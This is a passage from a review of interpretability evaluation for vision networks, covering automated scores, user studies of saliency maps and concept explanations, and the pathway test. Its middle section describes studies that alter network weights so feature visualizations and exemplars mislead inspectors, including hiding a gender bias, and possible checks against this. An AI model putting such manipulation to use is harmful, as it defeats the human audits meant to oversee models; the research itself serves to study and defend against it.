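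The score is supposed to separate features that people understand from features that they don't, but the study covered only two features, and most participants could name both. The study shows some match between the score and which images people find difficult, but even a precise correlation wouldn't show whether the score also matches which features they find difficult.

### Disagreement between metrics

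Chiaburu and colleagues compared the average autointerpretability scores of their 27 autoencoders with six other measures. These included the Monosemanticity Score, the accuracy of the reconstructed activations, and coherence, which measures how similar an autoencoder's two closest feature directions are. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6, and none of them included the autointerpretability score or the Monosemanticity Score. Recalculated from the published averages, the correlation between these two scores is about −0.33, which is not significant with 27 autoencoders.

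Whether autoencoders seem worthwhile can depend on the metric. For the last layer of DINOv2, the autoencoder's features had a higher autointerpretability score than the original units (0.35 against 0.28) but a lower Monosemanticity Score (0.050 against 0.060). Pach and colleagues had found that autoencoder features were far more monosemantic than the original units of CLIP.

However, some of this disagreement may come from the Monosemanticity formula. As printed, it divides by the number of image pairs, whereas a true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights. The results differ greatly for rarely active features. If a feature is fully active on 50 nearly identical images out of 50,000 and inactive on the rest, a weighted average gives about 1 and the printed formula gives about 0.000001. Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00 for sparse features, so they must have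 used something like the weighted average. Chiaburu and colleagues say they implemented the printed version, and their averages are all below 0.11. They attribute the low values to training on image patches, but the formula would also explain them. It would also explain why the original units scored higher, since those units are active more often.

They also measured similarity for different encoders with different vision models, whose scales may not match. Pach and colleagues found that CLIP's original units averaged 0.01 with one similarity model and 0.48 with another. So the result is a good reason not to rely on a single metric, but weak evidence that the two interpretability scores would disagree if both were calculated consistently.

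### Scoring features without written explanations

A score based on a written explanation depends partly on how good the explanation is. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this for language models by showing the rater five short passages, four of which activate a feature, and asking the rater to pick the intruder. Across 56 features, human accuracy averaged 65 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84. The human raters were the researchers themselves, so other people might do worse.

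They also tried a method, modeled on the forced-choice task, that uses a small language model to compare how similar passages are. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48. One likely reason is that it compares whole passages, whereas a feature may respond to a single word. The Machine Interpretability Score compares whole images, so it could have the same weakness for units that respond to a small detail, although its results for single units suggest this isn't a serious problem on average.

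Automated raters can also score well without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined tests in which a language model judges whether marked words in a passage fit a feature's explanation. In one widely used collection, the passages that activated the feature were usually cropped around the strongest activation. A rule that checked only whether the middle word was marked reached 97.9 percent accuracy (averaged over the two kinds of passages), compared with 83.8 percent for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the stored data didn't include them. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation. The caption-based score for vision needs a similar check, since a model might predict fairly well just by distinguishing strongly activating images from random ones. Shuffling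 the explanations between features, as well as the captions between patches, would test for this.

### Ranking, screening and replacing people

The evidence best supports using the Machine Interpretability Score to screen units. Someone with 10,000 units to study can use it to find those whose strongly activating photographs share an obvious theme, and to set aside those that will probably make no sense to anyone. A mistake about one unit matters little, because a person will look at the selected units anyway.

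Ranking models is riskier. A large gap between two averages probably reflects a real difference, especially if it comes from a cluster of units near 0.5. But a gap of two or three points could come from elimination or from the choice of similarity model, and the validation with nine models can't rule this out. The Monosemanticity Score can be used to compare features when the images and the similarity model stay the same. The caption-based score needs a user study with many more features, including obscure ones, before anyone uses it to rank models.

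None of these scores can yet replace people in testing a new kind of explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends testing whether people who have seen an explanation predict a model's behavior on new inputs more accurately than people who have not, though it notes that such studies are expensive and that the results may depend on participants' expertise. The case for human tests is particularly strong for feature visualizations, because nobody has shown that an automated score can predict which units' visualizations people will understand.

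## User studies of saliency maps and concept explanations

Researchers have tested saliency maps on people far more often than they have tested feature visualizations. A saliency map is a heatmap of the regions in one image that mattered to a classifier's output, whereas a feature visualization is supposed to explain what a unit responds to in any image. A concept explanation names or shows a property that the classifier uses, such as stripes, often by displaying image regions that share it.

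The most widely used saliency method, Grad-CAM, starts from the channels of the last convolutional layer. It weights each channel by its influence on the network's score *y* for a category, adds up the channels at each position, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$M_p=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k w_k\,h_{k,p}\Bigr),\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{k,p}}.$$

Here $h_{k,p}$ is the value of channel *k* at position *p*, and *P* is the number of positions. The result is a coarse heatmap, which the program enlarges to the image's size. The heatmap may highlight a fox's ears, but it can't show whether their shape, color or texture mattered.

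### The randomization check

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that needs no participants. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the saliency maps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change a lot. Grad-CAM passed the test, but the maps from some other popular methods hardly changed. They mostly traced the edges in the photograph, so they looked plausible whatever the network had learned.

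The check became a model for later evaluations of visual explanations, including feature visualizations, because it tests whether an explanation depends on what it is supposed to explain. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still be of no use to a person.

### Predicting the network's output

One way to test whether saliency maps are useful is to ask people to predict what the network will do with a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed 64 people 14 photographs and asked whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each. Each photograph appeared beside 12 similar examples, labeled with the network's successes and failures. The half of the participants who also saw saliency maps for the examples were right 60.7 percent of the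 time, compared with 55.1 percent for the others (p = .045).

The network was right about only six of the 14 photographs, but participants expected it to be right 67 percent of the time, so they did badly at predicting its mistakes. The paper's results section puts their accuracy at 46.9 percent for false detections and 36.7 percent for missed animals, but its conclusion gives 49.2 and 43.8 percent. The first pair of figures is consistent with the average for all participants, and the second with the average for those who saw maps. If so, the maps raised accuracy from about 30 to 44 percent on missed animals and from about 45 to 49 percent on false detections, and made almost no difference when the network was right.

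The researchers caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about different types of outcome. However, Müller's (2024) review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found a similar pattern. In tasks about the AI itself, such as predicting its output, saliency maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. Across all tasks, the maps often made no difference or even made people do worse.

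A larger experiment shows how much the benefit depends on the images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six saliency methods on 1,150 people. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. They saw maps only while studying, so a map couldn't give away the answer to a test question. The utility score is the accuracy of people who studied with explanations divided by the accuracy of people who studied without them:

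$$\text{Utility}=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanations})}.$$

The table averages the published accuracies over the three sessions.

| Task | No explanation, % correct | Best method, % correct | Utility of best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62 | 82 (Grad-CAM) | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 75 | 85 (SmoothGrad) | 1.13 |
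| Kit fox or red fox | 60 | 60 (plain gradients) | 1.00 |

For the first task, the researchers trained InceptionV1 on photographs whose backgrounds indicated the animal, and Grad-CAM helped people discover this. Three methods helped significantly with the huskies and wolves and three with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image, helped with both. None helped with the foxes. A control group saw maps of whatever was eye-catching in the image, computed without the network, and did about as well as people without maps, or slightly worse, so the benefits in the first two tasks don't come simply from having something extra to look at.

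Colin and colleagues suggest that maps didn't help with the foxes because they show which regions the network uses but not which features it detects there. Both species have ears and a snout, so highlighting these parts doesn't help much. In support, they report that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. Comparing easy and hard pairs of categories within one network would be a better test.

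### Judging whether the network is right

People often want to know whether to accept a classifier's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay participants a photograph, the network's label for it and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Most groups also saw a visual aid. Some saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. Another group saw a heatmap of the most prominent object, made by a separate program that ignored the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs from the predicted category that the network represented most similarly to the photograph being judged.

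| Aid, in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people judged the network's labels best when they saw similar photographs, and did significantly better than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either the photographs or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. A photograph of a nearly identical breed can make a wrong label look right. The researchers included so many of the network's mistakes and adversarial examples that someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 percent of the time, more often than any group in the dog task.

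Heatmaps do better when the researchers leave out the adversarial images and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepts any label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8 percent, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8 percent. But all three heatmaps beat the rule by roughly six to eight points, including the one that ignored the classifier. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from directing people's attention to the main object, not from information about the network. Testing a heatmap that ignores the classifier is close to a randomization check with human participants, and the result shows why it is not enough to compare heatmaps only with no explanation.

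On ordinary photographs of dogs, people shown a heatmap did worse than the automatic rule, while people shown similar photographs did slightly better than the rule (82.9 against 81.1 percent). In a follow-up with only 11 machine learning researchers, participants also did better on ImageNet with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM (76.7 against 68.0 percent).

A classifier's confidence is also hard to improve on as a way to detect its errors in medical images. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a program could use saliency maps to detect a classifier's errors on chest X-rays. They measured how much each map concentrated on a relevant part of the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the classifier's confidence. Adding it never raised the area under the curve, which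 measures how well a detector separates errors from correct answers, by more than 0.011. For one of the two networks, the relation between the maps and correctness reversed between hospitals. No radiologists used the maps in this test, so a person might still get more out of them.

Automated measures poorly predict whether a saliency map will help people. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between how well a heatmap located the object and how accurately people judged the label. Colin and colleagues found that a common measure of faithfulness, how much the network's score falls when the highlighted pixels are deleted, didn't predict utility either. The Machine Interpretability Score has predicted human performance on units much better, at least when people see photographs.

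### Trust in wrong decisions

An explanation could do harm if it made people believe a network's mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied this risk with 950 participants and four explanation methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with "prototypes", small patches of training photographs that the network treats as typical of a category. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the category names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

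| Images and method | Correct predictions believed, % | Wrong predictions believed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0 | 64.4 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. For BagNet on ImageNet, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones.

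Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in incorrect predictions, but this experiment can't show that the explanations caused the trust, because it had no group without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for answering, since the category names had been removed. People may simply tend to assume that a computer is right, as participants in the cat and horse study did whether or not they saw maps.

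Another task reduced the effect of this tendency by showing four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and asking which was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, people chose correctly in 71.2 percent of trials when the network was right, but in only 26.4 percent when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When people were asked instead which answer the network had chosen, they were right in 53.6 percent of the trials where it had made a mistake. The heatmaps therefore helped people somewhat to identify the network's answer, but not to judge whether it was correct. The heatmaps may still be accurate, because a network can mistake one bird for another even when its decision is based on the right part of the bird, and an accurate map of that decision would look convincing.

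The results for prototypes are less certain. *HIVE* simplified prototype explanations to make the tasks manageable, and Colin and colleagues object that complexity is part of what a study should test. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that *HIVE* hid the activation values and presented the prototypes in a way that doesn't match the way many prototype-based networks classify an image.

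The study of dog breeds gives better evidence that explanations can cause misplaced trust, because it had a comparison group. When the photographs were adversarial examples, people who were shown a heatmap or similar photographs as an explanation tended to accept the network's wrong labels more often than people who saw only its confidence. But similar photographs helped people reject wrong labels for adversarial images from ImageNet. Explanations probably cause the most misplaced trust when people can't check the answer from their own knowledge.

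People also value explanations more than these results justify. Participants in *HIVE* said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one.

### Concept explanations

Concept explanations are meant to supply what a saliency map leaves out. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang et al., 2025) tested three methods on 465 people, using the same procedure as the fox experiment. ACE, an older method, groups similar image segments into concepts, and CRAFT finds concepts by splitting up a network's activations. VisionLogic, the paper's own method, picks out the few features that are enough to reproduce the network's answer. It then blurs parts of the image until a feature's activation drops below a threshold, and highlights the region whose blurring caused the drop. The table gives utility scores,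 with accuracy again averaged over three sessions.

| Task | No explanation, % correct | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Otter or beaver | 89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 86 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic did significantly better than no explanation on huskies and wolves. On otters and beavers, it significantly beat the other two concept methods, but the paper reports no significant advantage over no explanation. People were already right 89 percent of the time without help on this task, and scores are divided by that baseline, so the maximum was about 1.12 and VisionLogic's 1.10 was close to it. This scoring makes a method look weak on an easy task. Every method failed again on the foxes, which counts against the idea that concepts solve the problem of showing what the network detects.

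A plain display of images can help people understand a network better than a concept explanation does. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two kinds of animal made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. They made color and block shape partly predictive as well, then measured how much the trained network relied on each attribute, so they knew the right answers. In the main study, 240 people judged which attributes mattered to the network. One group saw concepts, each illustrated by example images with highlighted regions. A second group saw 50 images in five columns, ordered by the network's confidence that they showed one kind of animal or the other. A third group saw images altered step by step to change the network's answer. The second group did better than the first, and the third did about as well as the second.

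The concepts in that study may have been poor, since even the five the researchers selected correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). But someone using the method on a real network would face the same problem, usually without a known answer to check against.

Even when a concept explanation reveals a flaw, people may not recognize it as one. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people decisions by a simulated AI about whether someone near a railway track was in danger. Five further images illustrated what the AI had supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was relying on the background, which had nothing to do with the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could be a bad sign. Yet their ratings of the AI's performance did not differ significantly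 between images with the same background (55.0 out of 100) and images with varied backgrounds (53.6). Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same one.

The AI was simulated and the participants weren't railway experts, so the exact proportions may not hold in other settings. But the task resembles interpreting natural exemplars, where a viewer must also notice what the photographs share and decide what that means. A person could see branches in all nine exemplars of a supposed bird detector and take this as a sign that the detector is precise.

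### Comparison with explanations of units

As with feature visualizations, saliency maps and concept explanations often help compared with no explanation, but their advantage shrinks or disappears against a simple alternative. Photographs beat visualizations in most studies of units, similar photographs beat heatmaps on ImageNet, and sorted images beat concepts on the block animals. Researchers in both fields found this only because their experiments included such an alternative.

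The two kinds of study measure different abilities, however. In a study of units, people without reference images usually have little basis for a prediction, since they don't know what the unit responds to. In a study of a classifier's decisions, they can start from what they know about foxes or dogs and from the assumption that the network is usually right. An explanation then has to improve on a reasonable guess, so a gain of six points in one kind of study can't be compared directly with a gain of 30 in the other.

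Another difference is that Nguyen and colleagues chose new photographs to match each image, whereas a unit's exemplars are the same for every image a person judges. Their success therefore doesn't show that a fixed set of exemplars would help anyone check a classifier's answers. The studies of trust have no direct counterpart for units, because a unit's activation isn't a claim that can be right or wrong. The nearest equivalent to trust is a person's confidence in their own reading of a visualization, which predicted accuracy poorly for most of the networks that Zimmermann and colleagues tested in 2023.

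## Networks altered to show misleading visualizations

The experiments with human participants all used unaltered networks. Since 2023, several research groups have deliberately altered networks so that a unit's visualization shows something unrelated to the photographs that activate it. Geirhos and colleagues, the first to do this with synthetic visualizations, thought such tampering might be rare in practice. They mainly wanted to know whether a visualization has to reflect how a unit responds to photographs.

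### Why a picture can differ from a unit's behavior

A network's accuracy on ImageNet depends only on how it responds to photographs. Activation maximization starts from noise and ends with a synthetic image, and the images in between don't look like photographs either. To measure this difference, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small six-layer network to tell ImageNet photographs from images at various steps of the optimization. It classified 99.49 percent of new images correctly.

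A unit can therefore respond to photographs in one way and to the optimizer's images in another, and no test on photographs will reveal it. If *F* and *D* are the activations of two ordinary units, say one for feathers and one for donuts, a third unit could behave like this:

$$A(x)=\begin{cases}F(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a photograph,}\\ D(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is an image from the optimization.}\end{cases}$$

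The visualization of *A* would show a donut, although the only photographs *A* responds to are those of feathers. Geirhos and colleagues proved that if the two groups of images never overlap, some neural network computes *A* exactly.

Visualizations also often activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so someone can change how the unit behaves at those extreme levels without changing its response to photographs.

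### The two proofs of concept

Geirhos and colleagues modified InceptionV1 by adding components that detect whether an input is a photograph and switch a unit's behavior accordingly. They shifted the last layer's visualizations by 100 places, so each unit showed another category's picture. They also made units show arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa. Altering every visualization in the last layer lowered top-1 accuracy (how often the network's most probable category is correct) from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. The researchers attribute this small loss to occasional mistakes by the detector.

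The ResNet-50 manipulation used the difference in activation strength instead. Visualizations of all 512 units in one layer became nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change. The method also worked on an earlier layer, on two layers together, and when the optimizer started from a photograph instead of noise.

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal behavior, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also compared individual predictions on two other sets of photographs. The altered ResNet-50 gave the same answer as the original for all 10,000 new photographs of ImageNet categories and all 5,878 photographs of objects outside those categories. The altered InceptionV1 gave the same answer for 99.52 and 98.62 percent of them. (An appendix also cites 99.49 percent identical predictions on ImageNet itself, but in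 the main text that figure is the detector's accuracy.)

### Same behavior, different picture, and the reverse

Geirhos and colleagues give two definitions of unreliability that don't match. Their verbal definition describes changing a unit's visualization while its behavior stays the same, but their formula describes two units that have the same visualization and behave differently.

Neither failure implies the other. A method that produced the same gray square for every unit would satisfy the verbal requirement, because nobody could change a unit's picture, but it would fail the formal one completely. If a method drew an accurate picture and printed the unit's position in its layer below the drawing, anyone could change the picture by reordering the units, but this would mislead no one.

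The formula describes the more serious problem for a person interpreting a picture. If two units behave differently but share a picture, the person can't tell from it which behavior a unit has. Two different pictures for the same behavior are a problem only if one of them suggests something false.

The mismatch doesn't undermine the proofs of concept, because each one shows both failures. The altered feather unit behaves like the original but has a different picture, and it has the same picture as the donut unit but behaves differently. The 512 units in ResNet-50 all kept their own behavior, but their new pictures are nearly identical to one another.

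However, the formula makes it very easy for a method to count as unreliable. It takes only one pair of possible units that have the same explanation but respond differently, and any explanation that leaves something out allows such a pair. Two units could share their top nine photographs and respond differently to everything else, so natural exemplars are also unreliable by the formula. They are reliable by the verbal definition, as long as the collection of photographs stays the same. In practice, we need to know how often such pairs occur in real networks, which the formula doesn't measure.

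### Later demonstrations without added components

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, point out that an inspector could easily spot the parts that Geirhos and colleagues added, especially in a standard network whose design is public. Anyone who can make visualizations already has access to the network's weights. Three later demonstrations left the design alone and changed only the weights:

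- Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, replaced the natural exemplars of whole layers of AlexNet, while the synthetic visualizations stayed largely the same.
- Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed the exemplars and the synthetic visualizations together.
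- Bareeva and colleagues replaced the visualization of one chosen unit or feature at a time, in convolutional networks and vision transformers.

Manipulated exemplars can hide a network's bias. In a 2023 study, Nanfack and colleagues altered 200 AlexNet units related to people so that the photographs that activated them most looked more balanced by gender. The network remained about as biased as before. Its recognition rates for baseball players in the two gender groups differed by 76.9 percentage points before the change and 73.1 after.

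### How much of each unit's behavior survived

These three studies preserved the networks' accuracy better than they preserved the units. The two studies led by Nanfack measured the change in a unit with Kendall's τ. Take every pair of images and check whether the image that activated the unit more before the alteration still does so afterwards. If *C* pairs kept their order and *D* pairs switched, then

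$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

so the share of pairs that kept their order is (1 + τ)/2. For a unit that had become unrelated to its former self, this share would be about 50 percent. The last column of the table converts the published averages in this way.

| Study and network | Pictures changed | Accuracy before and after, % | Pairs in the same order, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bareeva and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Visualization of one output unit | 76.1, 75.1 | not reported |
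| Nanfack and colleagues, 2023, AlexNet | Exemplars, fifth convolutional layer | 56.5, 56.2 | 77 |
| Nanfack and colleagues, 2024, AlexNet | Both kinds, fifth convolutional layer | 56.5, 56.0 | 87 |
| Nanfack and colleagues, 2024, AlexNet | Both kinds, fourth convolutional layer | 56.5, 55.7 | 36 |

In the fourth layer, most pairs of images switched order in the units' rankings. The network remained almost as accurate, presumably because later layers had adjusted, but the fourth-layer units now responded to images differently. A unit's new exemplars may accurately show what it now responds to, so this result is poor evidence that exemplars or visualizations misrepresent units. The fifth-layer result is better evidence, because units there ranked most images as before, yet most units came to share the same top photographs and nearly the same visualization.

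Accuracy is a particularly weak check when only one unit changes. In 2023, Nanfack and colleagues replaced the exemplars of a single AlexNet channel, and accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points. Deleting the channel would have lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so it contributed little to begin with.

Bareeva and colleagues took more care to show that the unit kept its function. They made the visualization of ResNet-50's "wolf spider" output show features of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The altered unit still separated wolf spiders from other photographs almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.00. About 72 of its top 100 photographs stayed the same (a Jaccard index of 0.56, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both sets), but the top one was now a Dalmatian. The new visualization therefore mostly misdescribed the unit, although the unit had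 acquired a slight response to what it showed.

The false picture had the Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the arrangement of the original photograph. Copies were nearly exact only in small networks for tiny images. Altering ResNet-50 more strongly made the picture somewhat more similar to the target by one measure, but the network's accuracy fell to 71.5 percent.

### Which units changed

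Someone who examines the whole network might still discover its real behavior, because in the InceptionV1 demonstration the units that supplied that behavior kept their original visualizations. Only the units that combined their outputs showed false ones. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later research to build a network in which every unit's visualization misleads.

Bareeva and colleagues altered one unit at a time and then checked ten others in the same layer. The visualizations of nearly all ten stayed about the same. The main exception was the "hammerhead" unit, whose average similarity to its original picture was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between separate runs on the unaltered network. They also repeated the manipulation on each of the ten separately, and it worked every time, so their success wasn't just due to choosing a unit that was easy to manipulate.

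In 2023, Nanfack and colleagues replaced the exemplars of a whole layer and checked whether a unit's old role had moved to a different unit. They found little sign of this, though they warn that their measures may be imperfect. Exemplars were much harder to change in AlexNet's first layers, which respond to edges and colors, than in later layers, plausibly because the rest of the network depends on this basic information and can't easily recover it once it is lost.

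### Checks and defenses

Bareeva and colleagues recommend comparing a unit's visualization with the photographs that activate it most strongly. This check worked in the two cases they examined most closely. The top nine photographs remained broadly consistent with the real function of both the "wolf spider" unit and a feature that responded to assault rifles but whose visualization now showed a penguin. In some of their other networks, the top photographs changed substantially, and a viewer had to sample more widely from the strongly activating images to recognize the original concept. They add that the check requires labeled test images and may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of data.

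This check also works only if the attacker hasn't changed the exemplars. In the 2023 study, comparing the exemplars with the visualization would have revealed the manipulation, since one unit's visualization still suggested cats when most of its top photographs showed goldfish. The 2024 study changed both, so a match doesn't prove that a network is unaltered. Changing both may not work well for some units. When Bareeva and colleagues applied the 2024 method to the "wolf spider" output of ResNet-50, the network's accuracy fell to 69.0 percent or lower, and the visualization resembled the target much less than with their own method. But they were testing a competing method, whose developers had mostly reported results for inner layers.

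Nanfack and colleagues came across another possible check in 2024. They reduced the altered AlexNet to a circuit, the small subnetwork of connections that mattered most to a unit. With about 30 percent of the parameters left, the unit's original visualization largely returned. But they also designed a further manipulation that targeted circuits directly, and it changed which connections appeared to matter. It worked less well on several circuits at once, and they conclude that defenses need more study.

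Changing the visualization method offers limited protection. When Geirhos and colleagues switched off all the random shifts and rotations in the optimization, the pictures looked quite different, but their detector recognized them equally well. Bareeva and colleagues tried MACO, which restricts the strength of spatial frequencies, on a vision transformer whose "broccoli" unit they had altered to show sea lions. The MACO pictures were also closer to sea lions than to broccoli.

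Adversarial training made visualizations easier for people to use, but it doesn't prevent manipulation. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, visualizations and photographs produced more similar activations, and some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its visualization did. Geirhos and colleagues still made a layer's visualizations nearly identical, though accuracy fell from 63.92 to 63.78 percent.

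They expect any specific manipulation to be easy to detect once people know about it. For example, an optimizer that stops at a moderate activation might avoid the false pictures in their ResNet-50. An attacker could adapt to that defense, as attackers have repeatedly done with adversarial examples. Such manipulation is a serious problem for anyone who must judge a network supplied by someone else, but less so for researchers who trained the network.

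### What follows for an ordinary network

The demonstrations prove that a visualization can be false while a network works normally, but they don't show how often this happens unintentionally. Each network was deliberately altered to produce a false picture, which is not a goal of ordinary training. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces misleading units, and say that answering this would require a much better understanding of which networks training tends to produce.

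Even so, the demonstrations refute an argument for trusting visualizations. *Zoom In* argued that everything in a visualization is there because it raised the unit's activation. That remains true of the altered units, since the donut does raise the activation of a unit that responds to feathers in photographs, but it does so only in images made by the optimizer. High accuracy can't rule this out, because it doesn't constrain how a unit responds to untested images.

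The studies with human participants suggest that visualizations of ordinary networks are not usually this misleading. People who saw visualizations of InceptionV1's units chose the right photograph well over half the time, which would be hard to explain if the visualizations were unrelated to how the units respond to photographs. A partial mismatch is still possible. Geirhos and colleagues looked for one by comparing, layer by layer, how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes visualizations and photographs.

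## Whether networks process visualizations as they process photographs

A network can produce the same output using different units. In the altered InceptionV1, the feather unit relied on one set of units for photographs and another for visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues used this idea to design the pathway test, which checks whether an ordinary network processes visualizations and photographs through the same units. For example, a good visualization of a "cat" unit should contain features such as paws and activate the earlier units that respond to paws in photographs.

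### The procedure

The researchers chose units in the last layer of InceptionV1 because each one stands for a single ImageNet category, so they knew what it should detect. For a hidden unit, they would first have had to decide which photographs show what it detects, and a mistake in that choice would have spoiled the comparison.

For each layer, they measured how similar its activations were for three kinds of image pair: two photographs of the same category ($s_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different categories ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and a photograph and a visualization of the same category ($s_{\text{vis}}$). The measure was Spearman's rank correlation between the layer's values for the two images. The rescaled similarity is

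$$S=\frac{s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.50, a cat photograph and an airplane photograph 0.30, and a cat photograph and a cat visualization 0.32. Then *S* = (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.10. The correlation between two cat photographs is 0.20 higher than that between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, while the correlation between a cat photograph and a cat visualization is only 0.02 higher, a tenth as much.

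The researchers counted 138 layers and sublayers in InceptionV1, the largest of which holds 802,816 values. They estimated that comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take about 1,800 years, so they picked ten categories at random, made ten visualizations for each, and calculated only a sample of the possible comparisons. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified.

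### The result for InceptionV1

The rescaled similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. In those first two thirds, a cat visualization was about as similar to cat photographs as photographs of pizza or airplanes were. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, gave the same result.

Multiplying every activation in a layer by ten doesn't change any of the three measures. The extreme activations that visualizations produce therefore can't explain the low scores by themselves, and the pattern of activity must differ too.

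Differences in early layers may be harmless, since a drawing of a cat has different edges and textures from a photograph but still shows a cat. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features, but argue that the visualization should at least match photographs in the middle and later layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects and more complex things. Their argument is a good one, because most of the 138 layers belong to the nine Inception modules, so the similarity probably stayed low until around the sixth, well past the layers that detect edges and simple textures.

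The rise in the last third is less reassuring than it looks. The optimizer pushes up a unit in the last layer, so the layers just before it have to supply whatever that unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations there needn't have come about in the same way. Model metamers are a clear example. These are images that produce the same activations as a given photograph at one chosen layer, although their content is different. Each later layer computes its output from the one before, so in a simple chain of layers the network treats the two images alike from that point on. Yet *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that people can't recognize metamers made for the late layers of a single network. (Metamers made for several networks at once can look natural.)

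### What a score near zero means

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images. Their conclusion depends on whether a good visualization would have scored much higher, and it might not have for several reasons.

In the example above, a visualization with a score of 0 would still have a correlation of 0.30 with the photographs, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that they have nothing in common. The score is also unstable in layers that barely separate the categories. If the two baselines were 0.32 and 0.30, an error of 0.01 in the visualization's similarity would change the score by 0.5. The researchers dropped the few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven neighboring layers. This reduces the noise, but the earliest layers still deserve the least weight because categories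 are presumably hardest to tell apart there.

A more serious problem is that the test compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, from 64 channels on a 112 by 112 grid. Photographs usually have their subject near the middle, while visualizations often repeat a pattern all over the image. The activations for two photographs could therefore be more similar to each other than to those for a visualization, even if all three images activated each channel equally strongly on average. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing images would show how much this matters.

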